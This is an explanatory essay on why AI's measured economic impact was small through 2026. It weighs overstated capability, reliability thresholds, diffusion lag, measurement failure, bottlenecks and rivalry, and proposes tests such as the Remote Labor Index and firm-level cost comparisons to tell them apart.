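# How to tell why AI's measured economic impact has been small: the observations that would separate the explanations

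## What has to be explained, and the four explanations offered

Artificial intelligence improved very fast between 2023 and 2026, but the economic statistics for those years showed little that economists could confidently attribute to it. Economists call this kind of gap a productivity paradox, a term from a debate about computers in the 1980s and early 1990s. The reason for the gap matters because the economy may stay much as it is for years if AI cannot do most paid work, but a large change may already be on its way if firms are merely slow to reorganise.

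The gain in capability is the easier half to document. AI systems beat people on a growing number of benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, and they keep reaching near-perfect scores on new ones. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested AI on something closer to a real job. They gave it the regular work of Epoch AI, a research organisation, and marked it by the standards that apply to staff. Their colleague Anson Ho had tried this with his own tasks in February, and AI failed all of them. By October the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the marking criteria on average, though the two results are not strictly comparable because Hong and colleagues used a wider set of tasks. Epoch had also begun to leave some of its routine chart-making to AI.

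The measured economic effects, by contrast, have been small. Rogelberg (2026), in *Thousands of CEOs just admitted AI had no impact on employment*, described a National Bureau of Economic Research survey of 6,000 executives in four countries, in which nearly 90% of firms reported that AI had no effect on productivity or employment over the previous three years. Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, saw no sign of AI in profit margins outside the "Magnificent Seven", the giant American technology companies. The economist Chad Syverson concluded in *Understanding AI and Productivity* (2026), for the Economic Innovation Group, that AI had so far had "remarkably little employment effect, positive or negative".

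Whether all this counts as muted depends on what it is compared with, and against past trends it hardly does. American labour productivity has grown by 2.3% a year since the end of 2019, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), compared with 1.5% in the previous business cycle and 2.2% since 1947. But it is hard to credit AI with the improvement. Syverson dates the pickup to mid-2022, when AI investment was still small relative to the economy, and doubts that AI alone could have started it.

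Forecasters never agreed on how much AI would raise productivity, and the shortfall is obvious only against the largest forecasts. Daron Acemoglu of MIT estimated in 2024 that AI would raise productivity by about 0.5% over a decade, or roughly 0.05 percentage points a year. An effect that small would not be visible in national data, so the lack of a visible effect is consistent with his forecast. The executives in Rogelberg's survey expected a gain of 1.4% over three years. Some of AI's boosters have talked of productivity growth rising by 5 to 10% a year, whereas Syverson puts the boost from past technologies of this kind at 1 to 1.5%.

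The premise that AI's measured economic impact has been small is itself less secure than it was. The Bureau of Labor Statistics now estimates that productivity grew at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest since 2020. Mutikani (2026) cautioned in *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher* that quarterly figures are volatile, but several such quarters in a row would leave much less to explain.

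### What productivity measures

Labour productivity is real output divided by hours worked. Statisticians calculate real output by dividing the money spent on a product by a price index, called a deflator, to remove the effect of price changes.

Suppose a translation firm's staff work 1,000 hours and translate 1,000 documents at $100 each, for revenue of $100,000. The next year the firm buys AI software. The staff work the same hours and translate 1,200 documents, but competition pushes the price down to $90, so revenue rises 8% to $108,000. The deflator falls with the price, from 1.00 to 0.90, so real output is $108,000 ÷ 0.90 = $120,000, and labour productivity rises 20%, from $100 to $120 an hour. If statisticians missed the price cut, they would report productivity growth of only 8%. They would also understate growth if the translations got better at an unchanged price and the deflator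 did not account for quality.

Some of that 20% comes from having more equipment, and total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per unit of all measured inputs combined, takes that part out. Suppose the firm's computers and software also grew by 20%, and that they make up 30% of its costs. Combined inputs then rose by about 0.3 × 20% = 6%, which leaves TFP growth of roughly 14%. Economists do the same sum for whole countries, usually with an extra term for the skills of the workforce:

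growth in labour productivity = contribution of capital per hour + contribution of workers' skills + growth in TFP

A country can raise its labour productivity just by buying more machines. Total factor productivity (TFP) growth is the part of labour productivity growth that remains after subtracting the contribution from machines, though it also includes the effects of anything statisticians failed to measure.

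Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"* defines a general-purpose technology as one that many industries use, that has a lot of room to improve, and that makes research and development in those industries more productive as it improves. The steam engine and the electric motor are the usual examples. Syverson thinks AI is plausibly the newest. If he is right, much of AI's benefit depends on what its users invent and rearrange around it, as it did with computers.

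### The computer paradox and how it ended

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote in a book review, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." His point, as Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues (2014) recall in *Return of the Solow Paradox*, was that productivity growth had slowed everywhere, including Japan, during what everyone felt to be a technological revolution. In the United States, labour productivity growth fell from 3.4% a year in 1948–73 to 1.2% in 1979–97, and total factor productivity growth fell from 2.2% to 0.3%, according to *Computers Can Accelerate Productivity Growth* in Issues in Science and Technology.

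Brynjolfsson (1993), in *The Productivity Paradox of Information Technology*, sorted the proposed answers into four.

- Mismeasurement. Computers tend to improve variety, speed and convenience, which deflators handle badly. A clothing maker that offers more colours and sizes can look less productive than one that turns out a single shirt.
- Lags. People and organisations have to learn how to use the machines. Brynjolfsson cited work of his own in which the strongest organisational effects took two to three years to appear.
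- Redistribution of profits. A firm may use computers to win customers from its rivals, through better market research for instance. The firm gains and total output stays where it was.
- Mismanagement. Managers buy systems that do not pay, because they follow outdated rules of thumb or are not acting in the firm's interest.

The mismeasurement and lag explanations are compatible with large benefits, while redistribution and mismanagement imply that there are no major benefits. Brynjolfsson leaned towards the mismeasurement explanation.

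He also estimated how much computers could have added to growth. The country's stock of information technology was then worth about 10% of its annual output. If that stock earned a 20% return, it raised output by 2%, and since it had taken some thirty years to build, this came to about 0.06 percentage points of growth a year. That is too little to detect in a five-trillion-dollar economy, so the national figures would have looked much the same whether computers were a good investment or a poor one. *The Solow Productivity Paradox* (Triplett, 1999) begins its review of the explanations with a version of this point, arguing that computers were a small share of the capital stock and so were not "everywhere" in the economic sense. The point applies less to AI, at least on the spending side, since Syverson finds that by 2025 AI infrastructure was "unmissable even in aggregate investment statistics".

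US labour productivity growth then rose from 1.49% a year in 1973–95 to 2.70% in 1995–2000. Jorgenson, Ho and Stiroh (2007), in *A Retrospective Look at the U.S. Productivity Growth Resurgence*, attribute almost 80% of the rise to information technology. Businesses using more of it contributed 0.61 percentage points, and faster total factor productivity growth in the industries that made it contributed 0.34. Oliner and Sichel (2000), in *The Resurgence of Growth in the Late 1990s*, had put the share at about two-thirds, comparing the two halves of the 1990s. Jorgenson, Ho and Stiroh also reviewed old data releases and forecasts to see what people had known at the time. In 1993 Paul Krugman had written that either the technology had been oversold or its effect had yet to arrive, and he leaned towards the first explanation. In January 1997 the Congressional Budget Office was still projecting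 productivity growth of only about 1.2% a year for the coming decade. Four years later its projection was 2.7%.

Anyone watching for the upturn in productivity growth would have missed it at the time, because the Bureau of Labor Statistics first estimated growth for 1996 at 0.8%, which looked like no change. The Bureau raised that estimate to 1.9% a year later and to 2.7% by 2007.

A decade of strong growth persuaded nearly everyone that computers mattered, but it did not settle which of the four explanations accounted for the delay. Lags fit the timing well. So does the smallness of the computer stock, which stopped being small when prices plunged and firms bought heavily. Measurement also played a part, since government statisticians began to count software as investment only in 1999. Acemoglu and colleagues doubt that economists ever properly resolved the paradox. They compared American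 manufacturing industries by the share of investment that went to computers. Once they left out the industries that make computers, the heavy users' productivity had gained only a few percentage points on the others at the peak in the late 1990s, and that lead had disappeared by 2009. Output in the heavy-using industries was falling relative to the rest, and employment was falling faster still, which is not what one would expect from a productivity revolution. Their data cover only manufacturing, so the gains may have been elsewhere.

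### The explanations for AI, and what could separate them

Brynjolfsson returned to the subject with Rock and Syverson in *Artificial Intelligence and the Modern Productivity Paradox* (2017). Their explanations for AI were false hopes, mismeasurement, redistribution and implementation lags, and they thought lags were the biggest. The list has since changed again. "False hopes" now covers two different complaints, that AI cannot do the work and that it cannot do the work dependably, and it helps to separate them. Redistribution is not one of the present four explanations, though it could be occurring alongside any of them.

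The first explanation is that AI's capability is overstated and that it cannot do most paid work, whatever its benchmark scores. Benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train their models specifically to do well on them.

The second explanation is that AI's success rate on most tasks is still below the reliability threshold, the rate below which handing a task to AI costs more than it saves. Even when AI's output is largely right, a person may still need to find and fix the part that is wrong.

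According to the diffusion-lag account, AI is already good enough, but firms need years to retrain staff and redesign work around it, much as they did with computers.

The final explanation, measurement failure, is that the gains exist but official statistics miss them or record them in the wrong years. Price deflators may fail to capture improvements in quality, and national accounts mostly leave out what firms invest in training and reorganisation.

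For AI to move the national figures, the systems must be able to do paid work, they must do it dependably enough to be worth using, firms must reorganize to use them, and statisticians must record the result. Each of the four explanations is that one of these conditions is not met, though more than one may be unmet. All four predict little effect so far, so the weak economic data give no reason to favor one over another. The data do count against the view that every condition is already met and the effect is huge.

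It would help to have a discriminating observation, meaning a result that is much more probable under one explanation than under another. In the debate over computers, for example, one explanation was that they only moved profits between firms. If so, the firms that spent heavily on them should have gained at their rivals' expense, and data on individual businesses should show a healthy return. But Brynjolfsson reports a study by Gary Loveman of 60 manufacturing business units in which computers contributed about zero to output. That result is surprising if computers only moved profits around, but not if managers were wasting money on them. The same result does much less to separate mismanagement from mismeasurement, because Loveman's output figures themselves depended on doubtful price indices.

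In a survey that Fortune (2026) covered in March, chief financial officers reported productivity gains from AI that were not yet visible in their companies' revenue. John Graham of Duke University, a co-author of the study, said the executives might simply be optimistic, as one would expect if AI's abilities were overstated. He gave more weight to a delay, because the gains they reported for 2025 closely matched the gains that revenue implied for 2026, which suggests that revenue lags by about a year. The gap between reported gains and revenue fits both explanations equally well, so it does not help to choose between them. The 2026 accounts will provide a better test, because a one-year lag would make the revenue likely to appear there and mere optimism would not.

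## Stating each explanation so that it can fail

A vague explanation for AI's small measured effect can fit almost any evidence. Someone who blames diffusion lag can always ask for a few more years, and someone who doubts AI's capability can object that the latest test was too unlike real work. Each explanation therefore needs a mechanism specific enough to rule out some observations, and its supporters need to name in advance a result that would make them give it up.

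### Overstated capability

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) gave probably the sharpest version of the case that AI cannot do most jobs in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. He calls diffusion lag "cope", an excuse for what the models can't do. He points out that firms hire people all the time, even though hiring is slow and risky and good candidates are hard to identify. An AI that worked like a person would be much easier to take on, because it could read a company's entire message history and shared files in minutes, and a firm that liked one copy could start another. Patel also borrows Steven Byrnes's point that skilled immigrants find work in a new economy at once, without waiting for it to reorganise around them. Patel concludes that if AI is spreading more slowly than that, it must be because it can't do what employees do. He also cites the revenue of AI companies, which is tiny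 compared with the wages of knowledge workers.

Patel thinks models lack the ability to learn on the job. He describes a biologist who had been looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that a model could easily be trained to do that. Patel answers that it isn't worth building a training pipeline for the way one lab prepares its slides, then another for the next small task, when you can just show a person what to do. Most jobs involve a hundred such tasks a day. Developers can train a model in advance on the skills that benchmarks cover, so scores can rise a long way before the model can hold down a job.

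Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, defended the diffusion-lag explanation when Patel interviewed him in February 2026. He said a large company that wants Anthropic's coding tool has to put it through legal, security and compliance reviews. Its leaders have to decide that it is worth, say, $50 million, then explain to managers two levels down how 3,000 developers will get it. Startups adopt the same product many months sooner. He described the overall pattern as "fast adoption, but not infinitely fast". The blogger daveshap, replying to Patel, lists further obstacles, including liability, control over who may see what, and rules about where data may be kept. Software vendors sometimes find it harder to get the data their product needs than to close a multi-million-dollar sale.

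These replies expose a weakness in the comparison with hiring. A company already has contracts, managers and permissions for new employees, and laws that settle who pays if something goes wrong. It has to build the equivalent for AI agents, but only once, because later agents can use what it built for the first ones. So the need for new processes can explain a delay of months or years, but it becomes less convincing as time passes.

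It is also least convincing for very small businesses. Patel runs one, a podcast, and he told Amodei that he had spent years trying to build AI tools for himself. He was still hiring people for tasks that start and end with text, which should suit a language model perfectly. The models did "a seven-out-of-ten job" of picking the best clips from a transcript, and he had no way to coach them to do better. His podcast has no compliance department that could explain this. If processes, liability and data access hold AI back, sole traders and young startups should already have handed most of their desk work to AI. If they keep hiring people to do it, that supports Patel's view.

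Patel's argument shows that today's AI does not resemble a human employee, because an AI that did would spread quickly. Amodei agrees with that much, and told Patel that he doesn't think human-level AI is basically here. But the argument doesn't show that AI can't do most paid work after a firm has arranged the work to suit it. Patel himself suggests that coding agents do well because a codebase holds, in written form, much of what a new programmer would have to learn. The disagreement then depends on how much other work can be written down in that way. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, lists a closely related question, the gap between AI's performance on clean and on messy work, among the four biggest unresolved ones in forecasting human-level AI.

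The argument is also a year old, which is a long time in this field. Wiblin recalls that the programmer Andrej Karpathy dismissed AI agents as slop in October 2025 and expected them to need another decade. Two months later, after trying newer ones, Karpathy said he had never felt so far behind as a programmer. Patel may have changed his view too. When he introduced *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028* (2026) in August 2026, he described recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI, as approaching.

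A test on a random sample of real paid projects could refute the explanation that AI's capability is overstated. An AI would get the same files and instructions as a contractor, with no special training for the job. If independent judges found more than half of its results as good as a professional's (an automation rate above 50%), then AI could do most paid work, regardless of what was happening to GDP. The sample would have to include long, untidy projects with feedback during the work, because those are the ones Patel has in mind. Researchers have begun to test AI on paid work, but not yet on so broad a sample.

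### The reliability threshold

An AI may be able to do every part of a job and still fail at the whole. If each step succeeds with probability p, the steps are independent and nobody repairs a mistake, then the chance of getting through n steps is p multiplied by itself n times. For a job of 100 steps:

- at 99% per step, 0.99^100 ≈ 0.37, so the job succeeds 37% of the time;
- at 99.9% per step, 0.999^100 ≈ 0.90, so it succeeds 90% of the time.

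An improvement of less than one percentage point per step turns a tool that usually fails into one that usually works. This result depends heavily on the assumption that nobody repairs mistakes. An agent that errs on 1% of steps but catches and fixes nine in ten of its errors has an effective error rate of 0.1%, so it also finishes the job 90% of the time.

By the same arithmetic, claims about how long a task AI can manage depend heavily on the success rate used. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimated that, as of March 2026, the time horizon at 50% success was between a month and several years of human work for software tasks whose results are easy to check. The post puts the 90% horizon much lower, but only as a guess. If failures occur at a constant rate per hour, the 90% horizon is about 15% of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about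 1.5% of it. A 50% horizon of a month of work then corresponds to three days at 90% and a little over two hours at 99%.

How reliable does AI have to be, though? It depends on what people do with the output. Let h be the cost of having a person do the task, c the cost of running the AI, and v the cost of checking its work. Suppose someone checks every output and redoes the failures by hand. The firm always pays c + v, and it pays h as well in the fraction 1 − p of cases where the AI fails. Using AI is cheaper if

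c + v + (1 − p)h < h, which rearranges to p > (c + v)/h.

Suppose a contract summary costs $120 when a lawyer writes it and $2 when an AI does. If a colleague can check the summary for $28, the threshold success rate is (2 + 28)/120, or 25%, so an AI that fails most of the time could still save money. If checking requires rereading the contract, at a cost of $100, the threshold rises to 102/120, or 85%. If checking costs as much as doing the work, AI never saves money, even if it is always right.

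Now suppose nobody checks, and each error causes a loss L. The firm pays c every time and L in the fraction 1 − p of cases, so AI is cheaper if

c + (1 − p)L < h, or p > 1 − (h − c)/L.

If an error costs $1,000, the threshold is 1 − 118/1,000, or about 88%. It rises to 98.8% for a $10,000 error and 99.88% for a $100,000 error. These figures assume the lawyer is never wrong, which sets the threshold too high. If the lawyer is right with probability q, the threshold falls to q − (h − c)/L. For a $10,000 error and a lawyer who is right 98% of the time, it is 96.8%.

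Together, the two cases show how AI could get steadily better with little economic benefit. In the example with the infallible lawyer, the $100 check and the $10,000 error, the firm should check everything when the AI's success rate is 95%. Its average cost is then 102 + 0.05 × 120 = $108, a saving of 10%. At 99.9% it should stop checking, and its average cost drops to 2 + 0.001 × 10,000 = $12, a saving of 90%. Nearly all of the saving comes in the last few percentage points, when the firm can stop checking the AI's work.

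Checking may well take this long in practice. In *Ten Reasons Why We Won’t See Productivity Improvements from GenAI*, the management scholar Thomas Davenport describes having his students prompt an AI several times, check the result for errors and edit it properly. They often tell him that this saves no time over writing the essay themselves. He also mentions "workslop", poor AI output that a colleague has to put right, so that the person using AI saves time while v falls on the colleague.

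The formulas also assume that people work as hard as before, which may not be true. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong, 2026) models a worker who chooses how much effort to put in, knowing that the AI will sometimes fail. When the AI's good outputs get better but its failure rate stays the same, the worker puts in less effort, and then has less of their own work to fall back on when the AI fails. Under some conditions, average productivity drops. The result is theoretical, but it describes a way better AI could lower productivity that would not go away with time. Aouad and colleagues distinguish this effect from the slow adjustment that followed earlier technologies.

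#### The Princeton measurements

An AI agent's success rate leaves out much of what a firm would want to know before it stopped checking the agent's work. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), from a group at Princeton University, splits reliability into four parts, drawing on aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures can kill people.

- Consistency is whether the agent gets the same outcome, in a similar way and at a similar cost, when it repeats a task.
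- Robustness is whether it copes with tool failures, changed data formats and reworded instructions.
- Predictability is whether its stated confidence matches its results, and whether it is more confident when it is right than when it is wrong.
- Safety, in a narrow sense, is whether it keeps to its rules, and how bad the damage is when it doesn't.

In the formulas, robustness determines whether a p measured in a laboratory will also apply in an office, and safety limits L. Predictability lowers v, because people can limit their checks to the outputs the agent is unsure of. Consistency also lowers v, because people can avoid giving an agent the tasks it fails every time.

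Consistency also helps to distinguish an unreliable AI from an incapable one. An agent that succeeds on 60% of independent attempts at a task has a 99% chance of succeeding at least once in five tries, but only an 8% chance of succeeding all five times. It can do the task, but not reliably enough for someone who has to depend on it. The Princeton score for outcome consistency is (2p − 1)², averaged over tasks, where p is the agent's success rate on a task. An agent that always succeeds or always fails at a task scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0.

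Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on 165 general-assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. They ran every task five times, rephrased the instructions, made tools fail at random and asked the agents how confident they were. Over 24 months of releases, accuracy climbed steadily, while overall reliability improved moderately on the customer-service tasks and barely at all on GAIA. The agents handled broken tools well, but many of them faltered when the instructions were reworded. Their stated confidence came to match their average success rate much more closely, and they broke the rules less often.

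Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* reports accuracy from 16.7% to 80.0% across the 15 agents. Overall reliability, an average of the scores for consistency, predictability and robustness, ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. The most accurate agent scored 0.54 on telling its successes from its failures, where guessing would score 0.5. A firm using that agent would get a good answer four times in five, but almost no indication from the agent of which answers were wrong.

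The preprint's formula for outcome consistency gave a zero to every task where the agent's repeated runs had different outcomes, and the team later corrected it. The team also closed several routes by which agents could reach the GAIA answers. The general pattern held after both corrections. But robustness to faults is already near its maximum, which makes the average rise more slowly. An overall score of 0.87 is also not a success rate, so it can't be compared with the thresholds above.

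In *New Paper*, a blog post about the preprint, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan offer the gap between capability and reliability as one reason the economic effects of AI agents have been gradual. They also describe how this explanation could be wrong. If an agent's accuracy gets high enough, the way it fails stops mattering, though they think unsupervised, high-stakes work would require 99.9% to 99.999%. A straight line through their reliability scores would reach 100% in about three years, but they doubt progress will be linear because they expect each tenfold cut in failures to be as hard as the one before.

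A more damaging objection is that firms already rely on people who make mistakes, and have reviewers and managers to catch them. Rabanser and colleagues accept that coding assistants spread widely despite imperfect reliability because a programmer looks at the output. Where checking takes little work, the reliability threshold is low and AI has probably been above it for some time. Unreliability can therefore explain why AI has not replaced many people, but it poorly explains why AI has not helped them more, unless checking takes a lot of work nearly everywhere.

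Researchers can measure this for a broad sample of tasks by getting c, v, h and L from the firms that do the work and estimating p from repeated runs under ordinary conditions. If AI clears the threshold on most of the tasks, unreliability does not explain its small measured impact. The explanation also implies that use of AI on a task will rise sharply soon after the success rate passes the threshold. A slow rise over several years would point to diffusion lag.

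### Diffusion lag

The electric motor is the standard example of a delayed technology. The economic historian Paul David described its slow adoption in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), which Syverson cites in his essay for the Economic Innovation Group. Edison opened his first power stations in the early 1880s, but in 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and they took about two more decades to reach half.

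A steam-powered factory had one big engine that turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the power down to the machines. Many owners who switched to electricity replaced the engine with a large motor. They kept the shafts, the belts and the tall building that held the machines close to the power, and they gained fairly little. The large gains came from giving each machine its own motor, which let owners arrange the machines in the order of the work, put up lighter single-storey buildings, and stop one machine without stopping the rest. But tearing down a sound factory made little sense, so much of this change waited until the old factories wore out. Manufacturing productivity surged in the 1920s, some forty years after the first power stations.

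For AI, the equivalent of the new factory is complementary investment, economists' term for whatever a firm has to add before a technology pays off. Syverson lists training, restructuring and new business processes. A firm that gives its staff a chatbot and changes nothing else is like a factory that only swapped its steam engine for a motor. If the average employee saves an hour a day, Davenport says, the firm could in principle do without one worker in eight, but few firms measure the saving well enough to act on it, and employees spend the hour on other work or leisure. He thinks redesigning a whole process to use the time takes years, even when it succeeds.

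Part of the benefit can also be lost inside the organisation. Cho, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Position*, multiply the potential benefit by two factors, one for how well a company's hierarchy gets AI expertise to the people who need it and another for whether employees have good reason to use it properly. If each factor were 0.7, the firm would realise about half of the potential benefit. They do not estimate the factors, but the multiplication shows how several modest frictions can combine into a large one.

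Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist on the Princeton reliability team, is the best-known advocate of the electricity comparison. Narayanan (2026) argues in *What will be left for us to work on?* that AI's effects will follow the path of earlier powerful technologies unless something like recursive self-improvement breaks the pattern. He sees no conflict with his work on reliability, because an unreliable product is one obstacle between an invention and its economic effect, and the habits of people and organisations are a later one.

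AI may well spread faster than electricity did, because it runs on computers and networks that firms already own and people can instruct it in ordinary language. It can also do some of the work of installing itself. Amodei gives the example of old software that has to be rewritten before a company can use AI safely. The model can rewrite it, but someone has to ask it to. Some of his customers have cut short their usual purchasing procedures to get the coding tool sooner. A commenter on *The Great Data Integration Schlep*, an essay about the difficulty of getting data out of large firms, points out that the change doesn't have to go through existing companies. But Lambert (2026), in *When will average people feel AI’s impact?*, thinks that society has more inertia now than in earlier technological revolutions.

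The hardest objection to diffusion lag also involves new companies. A startup doesn't have to wait for an old factory to wear out. If AI is good enough and established firms are merely slow, a new firm designed around AI should be able to undercut them, and competition should shorten the lag. Supporters of the explanation have to say why this isn't happening yet on a large scale, or show that it is. Licences, customers' trust and access to data are reasonable answers in medicine or banking, but less convincing ones in translation or web design.

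Anyone who attributes the small impact to a lag should also give a date by which they expect the impact to appear. Forty years passed between the first power stations and the surge in productivity, whereas Amodei speaks of large companies trailing startups by many months. An explanation that allows any lag from one year to forty cannot be proved wrong within a forecaster's career.

One test of diffusion lag can be run now. If AI's gains depend on reorganisation, firms that have already reorganised around AI should be pulling ahead of similar firms that have not, and the lead should grow with time. If firms that finished reorganising two or three years ago produce no more per hour than the others, diffusion lag is wrong. A lead would be weak evidence for diffusion lag, because well-run firms tend to adopt new technology early and might have led anyway. The absence of a lead would be stronger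 evidence against it, since the same bias should have produced one.

### Measurement failure

A country can also look less productive than it is because of how its national accounts treat investment. When a company pays people to build an office, the accounts count the building as output, but when it pays them to redesign the company around AI, the accounts record their hours and mostly leave out what they produced. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson based their productivity J-curve on this difference.

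A hypothetical insurance broker has 100 employees, each of whom produces $100,000 of output a year at constant prices. For two years, ten of them leave their normal work to train colleagues and reorganise the business around AI. In the third year they return to their old jobs, and everyone produces 15% more than before. The last column values the reorganisation at what the ten would otherwise have produced.

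| Year | Staff on normal work | Staff reorganising | Output in the accounts | Output with the reorganisation counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | $10.0m | $10.0m |
| 1 | 90 | 10 | $9.0m | $10.0m |
| 2 | 90 | 10 | $9.0m | $10.0m |
| 3 | 100 | 0 | $11.5m | $11.5m |

In the accounts, labour productivity falls by 10%, stays at that level for a year, and then rises by 28%. If the accounts counted the reorganisation as output, productivity would hold steady for two years and then rise by 15%. The fall and the exaggerated recovery give the curve its J shape.

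A second error affects only total factor productivity (TFP). By the third year the broker owns a $2 million asset, its new way of working, that appears in no accounts. If a normal charge for using such an asset (a return plus wear and tear) is 25% of its value a year, then $0.5 million of the extra $1.5 million is income from that investment, as rent would be from a building. True TFP is 10% above its starting level, but the accounts show it as 15% above.

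The general formula combines the two errors. Let Y be measured output and X measured inputs, N the uncounted investment and U the stock of assets it has built up. Write g for a growth rate, and let s_N and s_U be the shares of N in total output and of U in total income. Then

measured TFP growth − true TFP growth = s_U(g_U − g_X) − s_N(g_N − g_Y).

Early on, uncounted investment grows much faster than measured output and the stock it has built is still small, so measured growth is too low. Later, the investment levels off and the stock is large and in use, so measured growth is too high. When everything grows at about the same rate, the error is close to zero. Uncounted investment therefore makes measured growth too low only while it is growing faster than the rest of the economy.

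That lets us estimate how much growth the J-curve could be hiding. To take one percentage point off a year's measured growth, uncounted investment has to rise by about 1% of output relative to its usual share. In the United States, where output is roughly $30 trillion, that is an extra $300 billion. Taking a point off growth for five years in a row would raise the extra investment to 5% of output, or about one working hour in twenty if it were all labour. Such amounts are not absurd, since Syverson says that for other technologies the understatement could have lasted well over a decade and added up to a double-digit percentage. But reorganisation on that scale would occupy many workers, and it ought to be possible to find them.

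Syverson also warns that even persistently slow measured growth despite broad adoption does not show that AI is having no effect. He is right about the accounting, but the main objection to the hypothesis is that this leaves it compatible with any productivity figures. Measuring the investment directly would make it testable. A survey of firms could record the hours that employees, managers and consultants spend on training and redesign. If adding those hours back as investment left productivity growth about the same, the J-curve would not be hiding a large gain. Measurement failure could still be the explanation, because deflators may also miss cheaper or better output. Ruling that out takes evidence on prices and quality.

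The J-curve is easily confused with diffusion lag because reorganisation is central to both, and the same firm can have both at once. In years 1 and 2, the broker has not yet received the 15% gain. This is diffusion lag, since customers are getting no more than before and even perfect statistics would not show the gain. The missing $1 million a year is measurement failure, a mistake in the accounts. Counting the reorganisation as investment would restore the $1 million but not the 15% gain, so the two amounts can be told apart.

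Where firms have not begun to reorganise, the accounts are correct and measured productivity stays flat instead of dipping. Counting the hours firms spend on reorganisation is therefore a quick check. If they spend very few, they may be lagging, but the J-curve is not the reason productivity looks low. However, an hour of redesign is worth its cost only if the redesign works. If the broker's project had failed, the accounts would have been right to leave it out, but nobody could have known that in year 1.

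### Bottlenecks and rivalry

AI could be capable, reliable, widely used and correctly measured, and still add little to output. One possible reason is bottlenecks, which are tasks that AI cannot speed up and that limit total output. Suppose a project takes 100 days, its steps must be done in sequence, and AI makes half of the work ten times faster. The project now takes 50 + 5 = 55 days, so output rises by a factor of 1.8. Even if AI made that half instantaneous, output would only double. If AI helps with only a fifth of the work, it can raise output by at most 25%.

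Software may be an example. Patel asked Amodei where the "renaissance of software" was if AI was writing so much of the code. Patel noted that compilers already write all of the code that machines run, so the share of lines written by AI is a poor measure of productivity. Amodei agreed that writing 90% of the lines is a far weaker achievement than doing 90% of a software engineer's tasks, which include setting up systems, testing and writing memos. Someone also has to sell the finished software and persuade people to change how they work.

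Quality can be a bottleneck as well as speed. In the December 2025 essay, Patel refers to the "O-ring dynamics" of white-collar work, after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. If one bad part ruins the product, a firm that uses AI to do nine parts perfectly but gets the tenth wrong 30% of the time will have a good product only 70% of the time.

Some bottlenecks are tasks that AI can't do yet, and in those cases this explanation overlaps with the claim that AI's capabilities are overstated. Others, such as a two-year clinical trial or a planning inquiry, would remain even if AI were much more capable. If bottlenecks are limiting AI's impact, a firm's records will show that steps using AI get shorter, the time from start to finish hardly changes, and work piles up in front of the slow steps. If total throughput instead rises in line with the speed of the AI-assisted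 steps, bottlenecks don't explain the small impact.

The other way is through rivalry, which Brynjolfsson described as redistribution in the case of computers. Suppose two insurers share a market, each with revenue of $100 million. One spends $1 million on AI marketing and takes $5 million of business from the other. Its managers report, truthfully, that AI raised revenue by 5%. Then its competitor buys the same system and wins the business back. Both now have their original revenue and a $1 million bill, and neither dares to cancel. Cho and colleagues describe something similar among employees, each of whom does best individually by using AI, particularly where managers rank them against one another.

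If rivalry is the explanation, adopters gain at other firms' expense, so their gains can't simply be added up. A study that compares adopters with non-adopters would count the first insurer's $5 million as a gain even though the industry had gained nothing. To test for rivalry, researchers also have to measure what happens to the firms that lose business. If non-adopters shrink by as much as adopters grow, AI is moving business between firms. If the industry's total output rises with the number of adopters while hours stay the same, at least part of the gain is real. Rivalry is most likely in advertising, litigation and securities trading, where much of the effort goes into beating someone else, and it should matter much less in a hospital or on a farm.

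## Testing AI on real work

The most direct way to find out whether AI can do paid work is to give it some and have people judge the results. Those results don't depend on whether firms have reorganised or how statisticians count output. So if diffusion lag or measurement failure is the main reason for AI's small impact, today's models should already match professionals on most projects. If AI's capability is overstated, they should fail most projects however many attempts they get. If the problem is reliability, they should often come close, succeed on only some attempts at the same project, and make errors that a person could fix.

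A high success rate would be strong evidence against overstated capability, but it would not help distinguish diffusion lag from measurement failure. A low success rate would count against either of those being the full explanation.

### The Remote Labor Index

The broadest test of this kind is the Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, built with the data company Scale AI. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* describes the index as 240 self-contained freelance projects in 23 fields, including architecture, animation, game development and data analysis, that represent more than 6,000 hours of professional work. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* puts the projects' combined value at $144,000. The average project therefore took a professional about 25 hours and cost about $600.

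An AI agent gets the client's brief and files, and human evaluators compare its work with what the paid professional delivered. When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent's work was at least as good as the professional's on six of 240 projects, an automation rate of 2.5%. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports rates of 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, all tested by mid-2026. The Decoder gives Fable 5's rate as 16.1%. Stronger models have come out since, so the best rate is probably higher now.

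The increase is too large to be luck. Allowing for sampling error across 240 projects, Fable 5's true rate is between about 11% and 20%. But part of the increase came from better working conditions rather than better models. The Center gave each of the newer models a desktop with more than 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours per project, and a second agent that criticised its work and sent it back for revision.

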